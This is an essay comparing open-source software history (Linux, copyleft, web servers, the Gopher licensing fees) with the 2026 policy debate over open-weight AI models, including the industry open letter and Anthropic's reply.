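# Lessons from open-source software history for the open-weights debate

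## The argument from open-source history and the terms it uses

Open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it. The Linux operating system and the Firefox browser are familiar examples. A small movement practised this in the 1980s, and companies, universities and armies now depend on such software. The Open Source Initiative is the non-profit organisation that maintains the definition of the term. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), it cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users.

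Artificial intelligence (AI) developers must decide whether to publish their models' weights, a decision that looks much like the one software companies faced. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Some developers publish them so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Others keep the weights and sell access through their own servers, and their models are called closed. People who want weights published often argue from history. They say that Linux, the open web and encryption were open, that openness won, and that governments or companies that tried to restrict it failed or did harm. They conclude that AI will go the same way and that policy should let it. Whether that follows depends on what people opened in software and why openness worked there.

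### Source code, free software and copyleft

Programmers write software as source code, which is human-readable text in a language such as C. A program called a compiler translates this text into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor can execute. Companies that sell closed software usually ship only the compiled program, which customers can run but can hardly read, because it lacks the names, comments and structure that made the source code understandable. If an accounting program applies the wrong tax rate, a programmer with the source code can find the line that sets the rate, change it and compile the program again. With only the compiled program, the programmer would have to find one unlabelled number among millions.

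*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) recounts that users of commercial computers in the 1950s routinely had the source code. Closed programs later became normal, and the free software movement arose in the 1980s in protest. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* gives the movement's definition as four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute one's own modified versions. The second and fourth require access to source code. "Free" here refers to liberty, and a free program may cost money.

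The phrase "open source" came later and had a commercial purpose. According to the Open Source Initiative (2006), a group met in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after the browser company Netscape announced it would release its source code. The group wanted a label for this way of working that would appeal to business without the political associations of "free software". The initiative's founders then took the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, removed the references to Debian, and published the result as the Open Source Definition. Three of its conditions matter most for AI. Point 2 of *The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) requires a program to come with source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Points 5 and 6 rule out licences that discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour,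 so a developer cannot exclude users because of what they do with the program and still call the licence open source.

Some licences that meet the definition impose almost no conditions. Others carry copyleft, the condition that modified versions, if distributed, must carry the same freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that this reverses the usual use of copyright. The author keeps the copyright and uses it to let everyone copy and change the program, but only on those terms. According to the project, an employer that wants to sell a programmer's improvements as a closed product usually releases them as free software, rather than throw them away, once it learns that the closed product would be illegal. The best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License, covers the core of Linux.

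### How a model comes about and what a release leaves out

A model's weights are numbers produced by training rather than written by engineers. Engineers write a fairly short program that fixes the architecture, meaning how the numbers combine, and they start from random values. Training a language model then repeats one operation over an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This first and most expensive stage produces a base model, from which developers make others, mostly by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data to change the model's behaviour, for example so that it answers questions or refuses certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune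 them. Distillation, a different technique, trains one model on the outputs of another and does not require access to the other's weights.

Source code in the ordinary sense plays a small part in language models. A reader commenting on *Zuckerberg* (2024), a post on the Linux developer news site LWN, remarked that about 1,000 lines of C are enough to run one, and that everything interesting is in the weights and the training data.

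A typical open-weight release contains the weights, the architecture and some documentation, according to *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), which sets out a scheme for grading releases by completeness. Developers usually do not publish the data for the first stage of training, or the code that filtered the data and trained the model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, compared such a release to a cake without the recipe in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, which he wrote in August 2026 after Meta had published another open-weight model. In his examples, a developer who suspects that a model would be safer without text from Reddit cannot remove that text and train the model again, and a scientist who wants to know whether a model solves a test or has memorised the answers cannot check whether the answers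 were in the training data.

Some releases go further. Marcus names Nvidia's Nemotron and the research institute Ai2's language model, Olmo. Researchers had Olmo's full training data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so they could run an experiment that would have been impossible with the final weights alone. According to the Open Source Initiative, they inserted new information into the training data and watched how the model learned and then forgot it.

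### The argument in two letters

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published the first main statement of the argument on 23 July 2024, alongside new versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. His letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, opens with the large computer companies each developing a closed version of the Unix operating system. Few people then, he wrote, thought such advanced software could be developed any other way. He wrote that Linux gained ground first because developers could change it as they liked and it was cheaper, and later because it had become more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, with more software and hardware built around it. He expected AI to develop similarly. In the passages that LWN reproduced, he added that openness would spread the benefits of AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies and be safer than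 the alternatives.

The argument starts from the historical claim that Linux beat closed Unix. It adds the causal claim that Linux won because it was open, at first through price and freedom to modify and later through quality. The conclusion is a prediction that open models will win for the same reasons. Few people would dispute the historical claim, but the prediction also depends on the causal claim and on the assumption that the same causes apply to model weights.

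The second statement came two years later, out of a policy scare. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), reported that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of stealing American research through distillation. A group of companies replied with an open letter on 24 July, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its reasoning, in order, is roughly this:

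1. In the 1980s people widely believed that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and the pioneers of open source challenged that belief.
2. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, the largest technology companies and much of the American government, including the military.
3. It got there because developers anywhere could study, modify and improve it, which lowered costs and also created a shared foundation of knowledge.
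4. Open weights offer the same kind of goods. Organisations can build on an advanced model without training one, suppliers have to compete, and customers do not become captive to a single provider.
5. Openness also made software more secure, and it may make AI safer, because more people can test a model and strengthen it.
6. The United States should therefore support open models and avoid "premature restrictions", which would stifle competition or drive innovation abroad.

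Zuckerberg's letter is mainly a forecast about which kind of system will win, and the industry letter is a recommendation to a government, so one could be right and the other wrong. Open models could win the market and still do serious damage, or they could be worth protecting even if closed models stayed ahead.

The argument relies on open-source history mainly in its first three steps, but uses it twice more. The signatories place distillation in a "long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies", which they connect with the open-source movement. For the fifth step, they write that open-source software showed that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety "may depend" on the same principle. This wording is more cautious than the usual slogan.

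They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since released weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that prohibition would be the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI in any case and defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models have dangers of their own, because outsiders can breach or misuse them and may be unable to see how they fail.

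Irreversibility has long been part of open source. The GNU Project insists that the freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable", because a developer who could withdraw them would have power over the users. The software movement demanded irreversibility as a protection, but the 2026 letter describes it as a risk. Whether it is a protection or a risk depends on what the released software or model can do if misused.

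### Who signed, and what Anthropic answered

The letter first appeared with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the French developer Mistral, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and two open-source organisations, the Linux Foundation and Mozilla. Accounts differ on who organised it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft, while Axios, in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Google and OpenAI, whose main products are closed models, signed over the following weekend. Microsoft's page for the letter, also titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gave a total of more than 270 companies and organisations on 3 August, including Amazon.

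Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not sign, and Axios called it the only frontier laboratory to decline. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied ever asking for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be pointless, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

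Amodei accepts much of step 4. He writes that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagrees with the signatories at step 5. He sees no reason to assume that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. He also notes that guardrails on open weights are very hard to apply and that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. Still, he leaves the question to be settled by testing and mentions research into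 training methods that might make open-weight models safer.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, as do most of the signatories. The White House had accused Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, of distilling an Anthropic model. Before Amodei's post, The Next Web pointed out that this made Anthropic the only company in the dispute with a direct commercial injury, but added that this didn't make its safety case wrong. Nor does Nvidia's interest in selling the chips that open models run on make its argument wrong. Motives aside, the disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns whether a lesson from software security holds for systems with dangerous capabilities. Answering that from software history requires knowing why the lesson held in the first place.

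### The dispute over the name

Zuckerberg called Llama open source, and many people in the open-source movement objected. They complained about Llama's licence and, separately, about what any set of weights leaves out.

The complaint about the licence is the simpler one. Llama 2, released in 2023, could not be used to train other language models, and any service with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence from Meta, as Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source* reported. These terms break points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition. In its first protest, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Later versions moved further from the definition. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the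 initiative objected that Meta had begun to exclude people in the European Union. Its verdict did not depend on anything specific to AI, because a conventional program under the same licence would also have failed.

Open source requires software to be shared in the preferred form for making modifications, but it was unclear what that form is for a model. After two years of consultation, the Open Source Initiative answered in October 2024 with the Open Source AI Definition 1.0. It requires the weights, the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may keep data private where they cannot lawfully share it, as with medical records. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, volunteers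 testing models during the drafting passed Olmo and Pythia, a model from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and failed Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Grok.

Some critics found this too lax because it lets developers withhold data, while others found it too strict. The best evidence that it is too strict, from slides for a session of the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, is that developers have made thousands of derivatives of Llama, with new capabilities, without seeing its training code or data.

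That evidence supports a serious reply on behalf of open weights. The GNU Project defines the source code of a developer's version as the form in which that developer makes changes. People who adapt a model change its weights. They do not have the training data, and most do not want it, because retraining from scratch would be far too expensive for a task such as sorting insurance claims. On this view, weights are the preferred form for making changes, and whoever publishes them has published what matters. Even the Open Source Initiative accepts part of this argument, saying that training data is not equivalent to source code and that practitioners do not necessarily use it to modify a trained model.

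A reader of LWN objected that weights correspond to the compiled program, the training data to the source code, and the training procedure to the instructions for compiling it. The comparison holds in that nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. But people build useful new products by altering weights every day, while hardly anyone does so by altering a compiled program directly. The GNU Project's definition also refers to a particular developer's version, so the preferred form depends on the developer. For the insurance company it is the weights, and for Meta, when it builds the next base model, it is surely the data and the training code. The reply therefore succeeds for the freedoms to use and share a model and for much of the freedom to modify it, but it does poorly on the freedom to study it.

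The Open Source Initiative took a similar position in September 2026. It welcomed the industry's support for open weights and agreed that they offer more choice and control than closed models, but said they let people exercise only some of the four freedoms, and those "only to a certain degree".

### What the analogy has to show

Llama could succeed as Linux did without meeting any definition of open source, and meeting one would not guarantee that success. The analogy between software and weights holds only if whatever made open-source software succeed is also present for open weights. If Linux succeeded because thousands of programmers could read its code and send in corrections, then the fact that people can download a model is weak evidence that it will succeed in the same way, and it matters more whether outsiders can find and correct the model's faults. If Linux succeeded because companies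 could install it for free and make money on something else, readability hardly matters and the analogy may easily hold for open weights. Both explanations may be true of different parts of Linux's history.

The same test applies to critics. Paris and colleagues argue that the benefits of open-source software do not transfer completely to AI. Code and weights differ in many ways, but a difference weakens the argument from open-source history only if weights lack a feature that helped produce the benefits of open-source software, or if they add a harm that software did not have.

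Four differences between model weights and source code are often cited. People cannot read weights to find out what a model will do, as a programmer can with source code. Training a leading base model costs so much that only a few organisations can afford it. Developers cannot patch or recall weights after release, because the copies are on other people's machines. Finally, anyone who downloads weights gets the model's capabilities rather than just code, including the ability to do tasks they could not have done alone.

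## Where open-source software won and where it lost

Open-source software took nearly all of some markets and very little of others. Linux runs the fastest supercomputers and most cloud servers, but Windows still runs most desktop computers, even though Linux has been free to download since the 1990s. Anyone who uses Linux as a precedent for AI has to explain the losses as well as the wins, because AI could resemble either kind of market.

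### The record by market

Supercomputers are the clearest win. The TOP500 project ranks the world's 500 fastest machines twice a year, and versions of Unix, mostly closed, once ran 96% of them. Linux took over that share in nearly a decade (Hemsoth, 2013, *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run*). By November 2020 it ran all 500, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. LineShine in Shenzhen, first on the list that TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November 2026, uses Kylin OS, a Chinese version of Linux. *The World's Most Powerful Supercomputers in 2026*, a review of the June list by the hosting company Stackscale (2026), found Linux still dominant.

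Web servers, the programs that send pages to browsers, are a more divided market. The open-source server nginx had 20.4% of all sites in Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026), and OpenResty, which extends nginx, had 8.0%. Apache, the open-source server that dominated the early web, had 12.0% in Netcraft's *March 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026). Microsoft's closed server had about 1.2%, calculated from Netcraft's *December 2025 Web Server Survey* (2025), in which it lost 184,719 sites, or 1.13% of its total. Cloudflare is now the bigger rival to open-source servers, with 16.2% in Netcraft's *June 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026). It runs the servers itself and sells the service, so its customers never choose a server program. These shares are rough because monthly counts can swing widely, as when OpenResty lost 42.9 million sites in June and gained 39.5 million in July.

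The Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers* reported that Linux ran 90% of the public cloud workload in about 2017 and that Android, which runs on Linux, had become the most widely used operating system on the internet that year. The foundation exists to promote Linux, and its figures are old, but few people in the industry would dispute the trend toward Linux. Android is only partly open. Google publishes the core, which any phone maker may change, but keeps control of its app store, its maps and the background services that many apps need.

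| Market | Position of open-source software | Date | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Linux on all 500 of the fastest, by the count of It's FOSS; still dominant, according to Stackscale | November 2020; June 2026 | Some processors and networks |
| Web servers | nginx 20.4%, Apache 12.0%, OpenResty 8.0% of sites, according to Netcraft | March to July 2026 | Cloudflare's service (16.2%), Microsoft's server (about 1.2%) |
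| Cloud servers | Linux on 90% of the workload, according to the Linux Foundation | About 2017 | The providers' own management software |
| Phones | Android on well over half of smartphones | 2026 | Google's services; most of Apple's system |
| Browsers | Chromium inside Chrome, Edge and most others; Firefox at a few per cent | 2026 | Google's additions to Chrome; most of Apple's Safari |
| Databases | PostgreSQL and MySQL among the most used | 2026 | Oracle, Microsoft SQL Server |
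| Desktop operating systems | Linux in single digits | 2026 | Windows (a clear majority), most of macOS |
| Office suites | LibreOffice, a small minority | 2026 | Microsoft Office, Google Docs |

Browsers are hard to classify as a win or a loss for open source. Netscape's released code became the basis of Firefox, which from 2004 took a large minority of users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Google released Chrome in 2008, with most of its code public in a project called Chromium, and in 2020 Microsoft rebuilt its own browser, Edge, on Chromium. Almost everyone now uses a browser built largely on open code. But Google employs most of the people who write Chromium and largely decides its direction, while Firefox, the browser from an independent non-profit, has shrunk to a few per cent of the market.

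### Users who could change the program

In supercomputing, the customers were also developers. National laboratories employ programmers who know what their machines need. With the source code, they could remove components they didn't need, write support for unusual networks and tune the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. Stackscale ranks this technical control alongside the saved licence fees as a reason for Linux's dominance. That explanation fits the timing in the Linux Foundation's *20 Years of Top500 Data Show Linux's Role in Supercomputing Breakthroughs*, which reports that Unix dominated while supercomputers were built from increasing numbers of identical processors, and that Linux rose from the mid-2000s as the machines became complicated hybrids. Linux Pro Magazine's *Of the 500 Fastest Supercomputers, 455 Run on Linux* cites a Linux Foundation manager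 as saying that manufacturers' changes also went back into the kernel, so work for one laboratory could benefit everyone else.

Apache won the web server market in a similar way. In 1995 Netscape and Microsoft were each trying to control both the browser and the server, and they packed as many features as they could into their products. Apache's developers kept theirs a plain web server with a clean extension layer. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* explains that anyone could add a feature without asking permission or waiting for the next release. Most people who ran web servers then could write such extensions or worked near someone who could.

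Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006), in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, summarise a similar theory that Kuan proposed in 1999. She treated the choice between open and closed software as a make-or-buy decision. In her theory, if the users who would pay most for a program are mainly programmers, as with engineering tools, they will tend to make it together. Otherwise, as with word processors and spreadsheets, a company will tend to make it and sell it to them. The table broadly supports her theory, especially for office suites.

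People with very different levels of skill analyse data, so their choice of tools helps show who values open-source software. *The History and Future Prospects of Open Data and Open Source Software* (Batarseh, Kumar and Eisenberg, 2021) reports that experienced data scientists prefer open tools such as the language R because they can edit the code, while people with less technical tasks, such as drawing charts, prefer Excel. Being able to change a program is worth less to customers who mainly want support. The paper also reports that many large organisations with capable statisticians still pay for SAS, a closed package that cost $8,700 for the first year in one version, because it comes with detailed documentation and prompt support and handles very large datasets better.

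### Companies that paid for Linux to sell something else

Kuan's theory can't explain why open code reached phone owners and most users of Chrome, because they aren't programmers. It reached them because companies finished the product and gave it away to earn money on a complement, a product that becomes more valuable when another gets cheaper. IBM, the classic case, promised in December 2000 to spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. Customers who paid nothing for an operating system had more left to spend on IBM's servers, consulting and business software. Linux also spared IBM from depending on Microsoft. Google had comparable reasons to fund Android and Chromium. It earns most of its money from advertising, and a free phone system and a free browser let it reach search users without Apple or Microsoft controlling their access.

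One company's complement can be another's main product. Sun Microsystems sold expensive servers together with its own version of Unix. According to *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, an essay by a former employee of the Linux company Red Hat, cheap Intel machines running Linux, once dismissed as toys, were taking real work from Sun by the early 2000s. Sun eventually adopted Linux too, but the market had already moved on. The essay treats Oracle's purchase of Sun in 2009, for about $7.4 billion, as the effective end of closed Unix.

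### Why a free rival did not displace Windows

On the desktop, Linux ran into a network effect. People choose an operating system for the programs that run on it, and software companies write programs for the system that most people have. It seems natural to think that a free rival that also improves faster must break such a circle eventually. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat built a mathematical model of Linux against Windows to test this, and found that it need not. The model has four parts:

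1. In each period a new group of customers arrives. Each person either buys Windows at a price *p* or takes Linux for nothing, and *q* is the share who buy Windows.
2. Each system has an installed base, its accumulated users, from which old users gradually drop out. A larger base makes a system more valuable, because users report faults and other companies write programs for it.
3. Linux learns faster. Each Linux user improves its position *s* times as much as each Windows user improves that of Windows, where *s* is greater than 1. Leaving aside the users who drop out, the balance therefore shifts towards Windows by *q* − *s*(1 − *q*) in each period.
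4. Windows starts with a lead in value, *b*, which grows or shrinks with that balance. Customers differ in how much they care about the lead, and to sell to a share *q* of them Microsoft must charge *p* = *b*(1 − *q*). If *b* falls to zero, nobody will pay for Windows.

In an example with invented numbers, *s* is 3. To earn the highest profit now, Microsoft charges half of *b* and sells to half of the newcomers. The balance then shifts by 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1, towards Linux, and if this goes on Windows loses its lead. Microsoft can instead cut the price to a fifth of *b* and sell to 80%. Its profit in that period drops from 0.25*b* to 0.16*b*, about a third less, but the balance shifts by 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, towards Windows. Microsoft therefore keeps its installed base, without which it could not charge for Windows at all.

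Faster learning by Linux does not change the result, because Linux improves only through the people who use it. If *s* is 20, Microsoft needs a little over 95% of the newcomers, and it can still get them by charging very little. The economists prove that Windows keeps its lead however large *s* becomes, unless old users drop out so quickly that even winning every newcomer could not sustain it. They conclude that a company can accept a lower profit today to protect its position later, but that a loose crowd of volunteers can't reasonably be expected to plan like that. In the model, Linux would win if Microsoft did not plan this way.

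Microsoft's strategy fails if some customers will choose Linux whatever Windows costs. Suppose that *s* is again 20 and that everyone in each new group would take Windows except for 5% who are committed to Linux. Even if Microsoft gave Windows away, the balance would shift by 0.95 − 20 × 0.05 = −0.05, and its lead would shrink. Piracy helps Microsoft keep its lead. A pirated copy earns the company nothing, but it enlarges the installed base of Windows and removes Linux's price advantage. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said in 2002 that for most people in China, Windows and Linux cost the same.

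The economists looked for these effects in server shipments from 2001. Across 45 countries, Linux did worse against Windows where piracy was higher, although a pattern that strong would turn up by chance about one time in eleven. In a smaller sample of 22 countries, Linux did better in the ten where government organisations promoted open-source software, and this result was statistically stronger. But governments may have promoted Linux where it was already popular, so the result doesn't show that the promotion worked.

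Twenty years later, the model describes the desktop well but servers badly, even though the abstract of the 2003 version by Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat names servers as the market that inspired it. The model's exception for committed customers probably explains much of the difference. Companies such as Google and Amazon ran thousands of servers and wanted code they could alter, so a cheaper Windows would not have tempted them. The model also treats Linux as a passive competitor, which leaves out IBM, which backed Linux and could plan ahead as well as Microsoft could.

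Linux also inherited an installed base on servers, because companies with Unix servers could carry over their programs and their staff's skills with modest changes. Ballmer dismissed Linux in 2003 as a clone of an operating system more than 20 years old, but that similarity attracted these companies. Households with Windows programs had no such advantage in switching. Open office suites faced the same difficulty, because their users had to exchange documents with people who used Microsoft's.

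### What the $8.8 trillion measures

The Open Source Initiative cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion. The figure comes from a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold, but open-source software is free and nobody records the quantity. *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub* (Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues, 2022) had found no standard method for measuring the scope and impact of open-source software.

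In *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated what it would cost to replace open-source software. They measured how much the software is used by combining data from companies that scan other firms' products for open-source components with data from a scan of nearly nine million websites. To estimate the replacement cost, they counted the lines of code in each package, estimated the hours a programmer would need to write it again, and multiplied by wages.

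This gave them two totals. The supply-side value, the cost of rewriting every widely used package once, is about $4.15 billion (range $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion). The demand-side value, the cost if every firm had to rewrite for itself each package it uses, is $8.8 trillion (range $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion). Since firms spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, the economists concluded that without open source they would have to spend about 3.5 times as much.

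Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objected that firms would not each rewrite the code they use. If open-source software vanished, somebody would write each package once and sell it. An appendix to the working paper puts the figure for this case at $177 million, which would leave total spending on software almost unchanged. Whitacre, who worked at the software company Sentry, thought this case much closer to what would really happen. His objection to the $8.8 trillion is persuasive, because no economy would pay for the same code thousands of times. But $177 million is also strange, because it is less than the code would cost to write once, and a seller with no open competitor might charge a good deal more. The dispute does not undermine the supply-side figure, which Whitacre accepts within its limits and which shows that a few billion dollars' worth of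 programming supplies firms all over the world.

Very few people did that programming. About 3,000 developers, 5% of those in the data, produced over 93% of the supply-side value and 96% of the demand-side value. The Decoder's *Study*, a news report on the working paper, adds that these developers contributed to many projects, so a few popular packages don't account for the concentration. It also notes that the estimate leaves out operating systems, and therefore Linux. The industry letter of July 2026 credits open source to developers anywhere who could study and improve it. Developers anywhere were allowed to do so, but this small group produced most of the value.

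### Who kept the profit

Most of the money went to companies that used open-source software to sell something else. *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* argues that the largest fortunes came from no longer having to rent an operating system, and names Google, Amazon, Facebook and Netflix. Millions of smaller businesses also gained, because they could try an idea before they had the revenue for an enterprise contract. Some companies made money from Linux itself, including Red Hat, which IBM bought for $34 billion in 2019. Cloud providers earn far more than that by renting out servers that run Linux.

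This most affected companies whose main product was open-source software. They gave the software away and hoped to earn money from support or from running it for customers. Then Amazon and other cloud providers began to sell the same programs as a service, as the licences allowed. Ordinary copyleft gave no protection, because its conditions apply when someone distributes a program, and a cloud provider keeps the program on its own machines.

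MongoDB, which makes a database of the same name, acted first. In October 2018 it replaced its strict copyleft licence, which already covered modified programs offered over a network, with its own Server Side Public License. The new licence requires anyone who sells the database as a service to also publish the code for the rest of that service, including the tools for backup and monitoring. Large cloud providers were unlikely to accept that. Elastic, whose search engine Amazon was selling as a service, adopted the same licence in 2021 as one of two options. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, switched in 2023 to a licence that forbids competing products. Its rivals were mostly smaller companies. Redis, another database company, changed its licence in 2024. The Open Source Initiative accepts none of the new licences as open source.

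The four companies presented the change as self-defence against free riders. Critics replied that the companies had freely chosen the old licences, had become popular because of them, often with help from outside contributors, and had changed the terms only once customers depended on the product. Both descriptions seem accurate. Elastic and Redis later added a recognised open-source licence again, after outsiders had copied the older code and started developing rival versions, known as forks. All four programs had won users, but the dispute arose because another company owned the servers, the complement to the software, and collected much of the revenue.

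### Whom open source made free

Shreeharsh Kelkar, who writes about technology and society, published the essay *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* on 30 October 2026. Kelkar argues that the free software movement failed in its original political aim of giving freedom to computer users, and freed developers instead. In the first decades of computing, when customers still received source code, users and developers were often the same people, because a laboratory that bought a machine wrote or altered its own programs. Universities could license Unix for between $150 and $800 and modify it freely for internal use. The free software movement had people like these in mind when it spoke of users. Later, most users could not program, and the movement's methods kept serving those who could. Kelkar attributes this to changes in the world around the movement, not to corruption or betrayal.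 He is concerned that researchers who now want an open alternative to the large AI laboratories agree on open weights as a means but may want quite different things from it.

The table largely supports him. Open source won most completely on machines that programmers manage, and did worst in desktop systems and office suites, which non-programmers use all day. Android phones fit this pattern even though they are full of open-source code, because in most cases their owners can't replace the system without losing services that everyday apps require. Much software has also moved off the user's machine. *Open-Source Software in the Age of AI* dates this to about 2010, when cloud services and mobile apps began to keep people's data on distant servers, and an open-source program is of little use to people who can't get their own data into it.

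Still, Kelkar understates what ordinary users gained. Firefox gave millions of people who would never read its code an alternative to Internet Explorer when Microsoft had little reason to improve it. Cheap phones and free websites owe a good deal to software with no license fees. People value these gains in price and choice, even though the free software movement wanted users to have control.

Saying that developers won may also be too generous. Programmers at MongoDB and Redis were as free as anyone to study and change code, but their employers still decided that openness was costing them too much. *Open Source Power*, a post endorsing an essay by Erlend Sogge Heggen, goes further, arguing that open source moved wealth and power upwards, away from contributors. The profits described above fit that complaint better than they fit the claim that developers won, because the largest gains went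 to companies that employed many developers and owned the servers.

### The conditions behind the wins

Open-source software did best where its users could improve it or a company would improve it for them. Such a company needed another product to sell, and it kept funding open code only while it kept enough of that product's revenue. Switching also had to be easy. Unix programs needed only modest changes to run on Linux, and a new browser could open the same web pages as the old one because the web's protocols were open. Desktop Linux could not run most Windows programs, and Microsoft had the profits to defend its installed base there. Users also had to be able to run the software on their own machines, without relying on data or services that a competitor controlled.

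Only the ability to improve the software depends on source code, which mattered mainly because it let people change the program. The other conditions concern money, compatibility and control of the machine, and open weights could meet them too. The Linux-Windows model is less encouraging for open weights, because in it the free product has the advantage of faster learning from its users and still doesn't displace the incumbent. A developer that publishes weights may lack even that advantage, since a downloaded model sends no usage data back, while the operator of a closed model can see how customers use its service.

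## The open web and closed platforms

Supporters of open weights cite the web alongside Linux, but the web was open in a different way. Linux is a program, while the web is mainly a protocol (a published set of rules for exchanging messages between computers), together with a format for writing pages. Anyone who follows the rules can put up a site or write a browser, and the browser and server software can each be open or closed.

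In the early 1990s most people who went online from home used a closed service such as CompuServe, Prodigy or America Online (AOL). Subscribers dialled into the company's computers with its own program, usually paid by the hour, and saw mostly what the company had arranged to offer. A newspaper that wanted to appear on AOL had to negotiate a contract, and AOL decided where in its menus the paper went. These services worked well for beginners because they handled billing, kept some order in the chat rooms and needed only one program. The internet of the time offered none of this.

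Microsoft shipped the software for its closed service, the Microsoft Network (MSN), with Windows 95 in August 1995. By then a publisher could set up a web server and reach everyone who had a browser, without Microsoft's permission. By the end of 1996 Microsoft had moved MSN to the web. AOL lasted longer because it sold access to the web as well as its own material, and it had more than 26 million American subscribers in 2002. Many of them used it mainly to get onto the web, and left when broadband companies sold them a faster connection.

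### The Gopher fees of 1993

The web also had a rival on the internet itself. Programmers at the University of Minnesota released Gopher in April 1991. It listed files from computers around the world in plain menus, so users could find a document without knowing which machine held it. MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) recounts that a handful of people wrote Gopher in about three weeks, against the wishes of a university committee that wanted a mainframe system. In March 1992 Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the web at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, suggested combining the two systems. Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, looked at the web and declined. The web had no pictures yet and, as he recalls, ran only on one uncommon make of computer.

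By February 1993 the University of Minnesota wanted income from businesses that used Gopher. Its licence let anyone use, copy and modify the software non-commercially, but commercial use required permission. Johnson (1993), in *gopher licensing*, a message to Gopher's online discussion group, asked whether the university also claimed the protocol. He said that if so, he would look for an alternative and stop contributing. McCahill answered the next day that the university claimed only the code it had written, and that people who wrote their own Gopher programs could do as they liked with them. Johnson was satisfied. Another member, Edward Vielmetti, who worked for an internet company, asked whether he would have to buy back the code he had contributed.

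Users became more critical in March, when they learned the prices. Franks (1993), in *FYI*, cited 7.5% of gross receipts and $5,000 a year. Franks, a mathematician, had called McCahill's answer very reasonable two weeks earlier. He had hoped that Gopher would carry scholarly journals, which could not afford such terms. He now thought there was a good chance that greed had killed Gopher, and he saw a golden opportunity for the web. The Gopher team replied in an open letter that the university was cutting budgets and could not justify spending more on Gopher without getting something in return.

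On 30 April CERN gave up all rights to the web's basic browser, server and library of common code. *Licensing the Web*, by Smith and Flückiger, reproduces the statement, which lets anyone "use, duplicate, modify and distribute" the code. According to The History of the Web, Berners-Lee was already discussing an open licence with CERN when Minnesota's fees became known, so the release may not have been a response to them. In November 1994 CERN kept the copyright on the next version of its server, which remained free, because it had come to worry that companies would turn the code into closed products.

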